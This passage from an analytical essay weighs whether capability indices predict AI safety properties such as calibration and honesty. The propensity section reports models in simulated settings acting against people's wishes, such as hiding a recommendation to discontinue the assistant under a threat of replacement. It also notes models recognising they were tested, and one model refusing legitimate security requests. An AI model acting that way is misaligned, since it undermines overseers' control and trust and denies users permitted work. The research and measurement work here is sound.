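The scatter around the trend is as large as before, but the trend covers a narrower range. The table applies this formula to the two correlations above and to the 0.86 between accuracy and calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam. The last three columns treat the rank correlation as an ordinary correlation between normally distributed scores.

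| Correlation across all models | Variation explained | Chance of picking the better of two random models | Correlation with half the spread of scores | Correlation with a quarter of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 18% | 64% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 0.65 | 42% | 73% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.86 | 74% | 83% | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Guessing which of two models does better on a safety measurement would be right 50% of the time. For a capability index to be right nine times in ten, its correlation with the safety measurement would have to be about 0.95. The correlation weakens when the models being compared are closer in capability. If the index correlates at 0.65 across a full set of models, it explains only about 4% of the variation in the safety measurement among models whose capability scores have a quarter of the spread.

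A quarter is a generous assumption for many real choices. The three tiers of GPT-5.6 are within five ECI points of each other, while Epoch AI's table spans more than 100 points. Uncertainty in the scores weakens prediction further. The 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the true scores of a group of leading models had a standard deviation of 2 points, errors of that size would reduce any correlation by about a quarter.

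The evidence so far doesn't meet either condition. On Humanity's Last Exam, the correlation falls to 0.22 among the 11 most accurate models. Within one family, Claude Opus 4.6 reversed the expected order of probabilities as often as Claude Haiku 4.5. In some long-range numerical forecasts, the relation between ECI and quality changes sign.

### What drives unsanctioned behaviour

People might also hope that an index would reveal something about a model's motives. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings where they could act against people's wishes. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide a recommendation to discontinue the assistant.

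The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. They included a threat of replacement, a conflict between the model's goal and people's goals, and whether the forbidden action would work. The other six included the date, irrelevant text and instructions to act independently.

They then fitted logistic regressions to more than 600,000 runs. Let $A$ be the improvement in fit from adding only the strategic features, $B$ the improvement from only the other features, and $C$ the improvement from all 12. The share that they credit to strategic features is

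$$\frac{A-B+C}{2C}$$

If $A$ were 60, $B$ were 50 and $C$ were 100, the share would be 55%. In the actual results, strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of the explained behaviour, and the share for most models was between 30% and 70%.

Järviniemi and colleagues found no strong trend when they plotted this share against ECI. They also found no clear trend in their main analysis, which grouped models mostly by the length of task the models could complete. A scatter plot can't rule out a modest relation, and the researchers consider their findings about capability inconclusive.

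One feature, goal conflict, did seem to matter more for more capable models, but much of this difference came from a setting in which a user asks the assistant to email an objection to a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email, and the study counted asking as unsanctioned behavior. When the researchers left out the four most ambiguous settings, the effect of goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

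The strategic share describes what unsanctioned behaviour depends on, not how often it happens. A feature that raises the rate of such behaviour from 1% to 2% has about the same effect on this scale as one that raises it from 33% to 50%. Two models could therefore have the same strategic share and very different rates of unsanctioned behaviour. Some models, especially the Claude 4.5 generation, often recognised that they were being tested, so their behaviour in ordinary use may differ.

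### Should safety research ignore what capability improves?

Ren and colleagues argue that safety research should concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse as models become more capable. Among their pretrained models, capability correlated at 0.965 with the computing power used in training. Developers will have more computing power in the future, so a property that rises with capability will probably improve even without special effort.

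Ren and colleagues also worry that a developer could train a larger model, score higher on a "safety" benchmark that mostly measures capability, and present the result as progress on safety. A norm of comparing safety methods on the same model would avoid this, but they consider such norms too easy to ignore. Early research on robustness to corrupted inputs used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer measures that exclude capability by design, such as RMS calibration error.

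This is a sensible way to choose research projects, but a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to deploy. A correlation describes how models rank, not how well calibrated each one is. If five models in order of capability had calibration errors of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, the correlation would be perfect and every model would still be badly calibrated. Improvement can also be too slow to offset wider use. If a model's error rate halves while people use it for ten times as many decisions, the number of errors grows fivefold.

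Another difficulty is that safety research may cause the correlation. Developers apply new post-training methods to their newest models, which also tend to be their most capable. If researchers stopped working on a property because it was improving, it might stop improving. Ren and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that TruthfulQA scores correlated at 0.70 with capability even among models without post-training. But this result covers only one benchmark, and post-training clearly affects calibration.

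Correlations can also stop holding. In the 2024 sample, more capable models were more likely to echo a user's opinion, but Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that a developer can move a property against the trend, although one upgrade doesn't refute the earlier correlation. Another developer could just as easily make a property worse while raising the model's index score. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

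A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark useful, because a test that graded models by coin toss would be uncorrelated with it and still measure nothing.

### What developers disclose

System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, provide some direct evidence on honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists truthfulness, not deceiving, and calibration as parts of honesty. Calibration there includes not guessing when confidence is low. According to the summary, Anthropic tested for factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", and also tested whether the model resists false premises and pressure to give in. The model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty metric.

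Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 5 gives some support to using capability as a rough guide to safety among Anthropic's own models. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, including hallucination, but worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. However, on cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate requests more often.

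Published figures can also change after release. OpenAI (2026) corrected the HealthBench results in its GPT-6 Astra system card on 22 September, less than three weeks after launch, because the evaluation had been misconfigured. The same day, it added results from updated versions of some alignment evaluations. Anyone comparing models across cards needs to check that the figures come from the same version of a test.

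A proxy is most useful when direct measurement is slow or expensive, and coherence is neither. Potash's runs cost about \$4 for GPT-6.1 Sol, \$18 for Claude Opus 5.5 and \$70 for Grok 4.7, the most expensive of the seven models. Calibration on existing question sets needs little more than an extra request for the model's confidence. An index publisher could therefore report the following figures beside each score, using the same model version and reasoning setting:

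- accuracy, average confidence and ECE on one common set of questions, with the method of obtaining confidence
- the chance that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one
- the error rate among answers given with more than 95% confidence, and how many such answers there were
- the rate of abstention on unanswerable questions and on answerable questions about the same subjects
- the gap between direct probabilities and those implied by the model's other answers, with variation from rewording reported separately
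- agreement between repeated and reworded attempts, with separate figures for questions the model usually gets right and usually gets wrong
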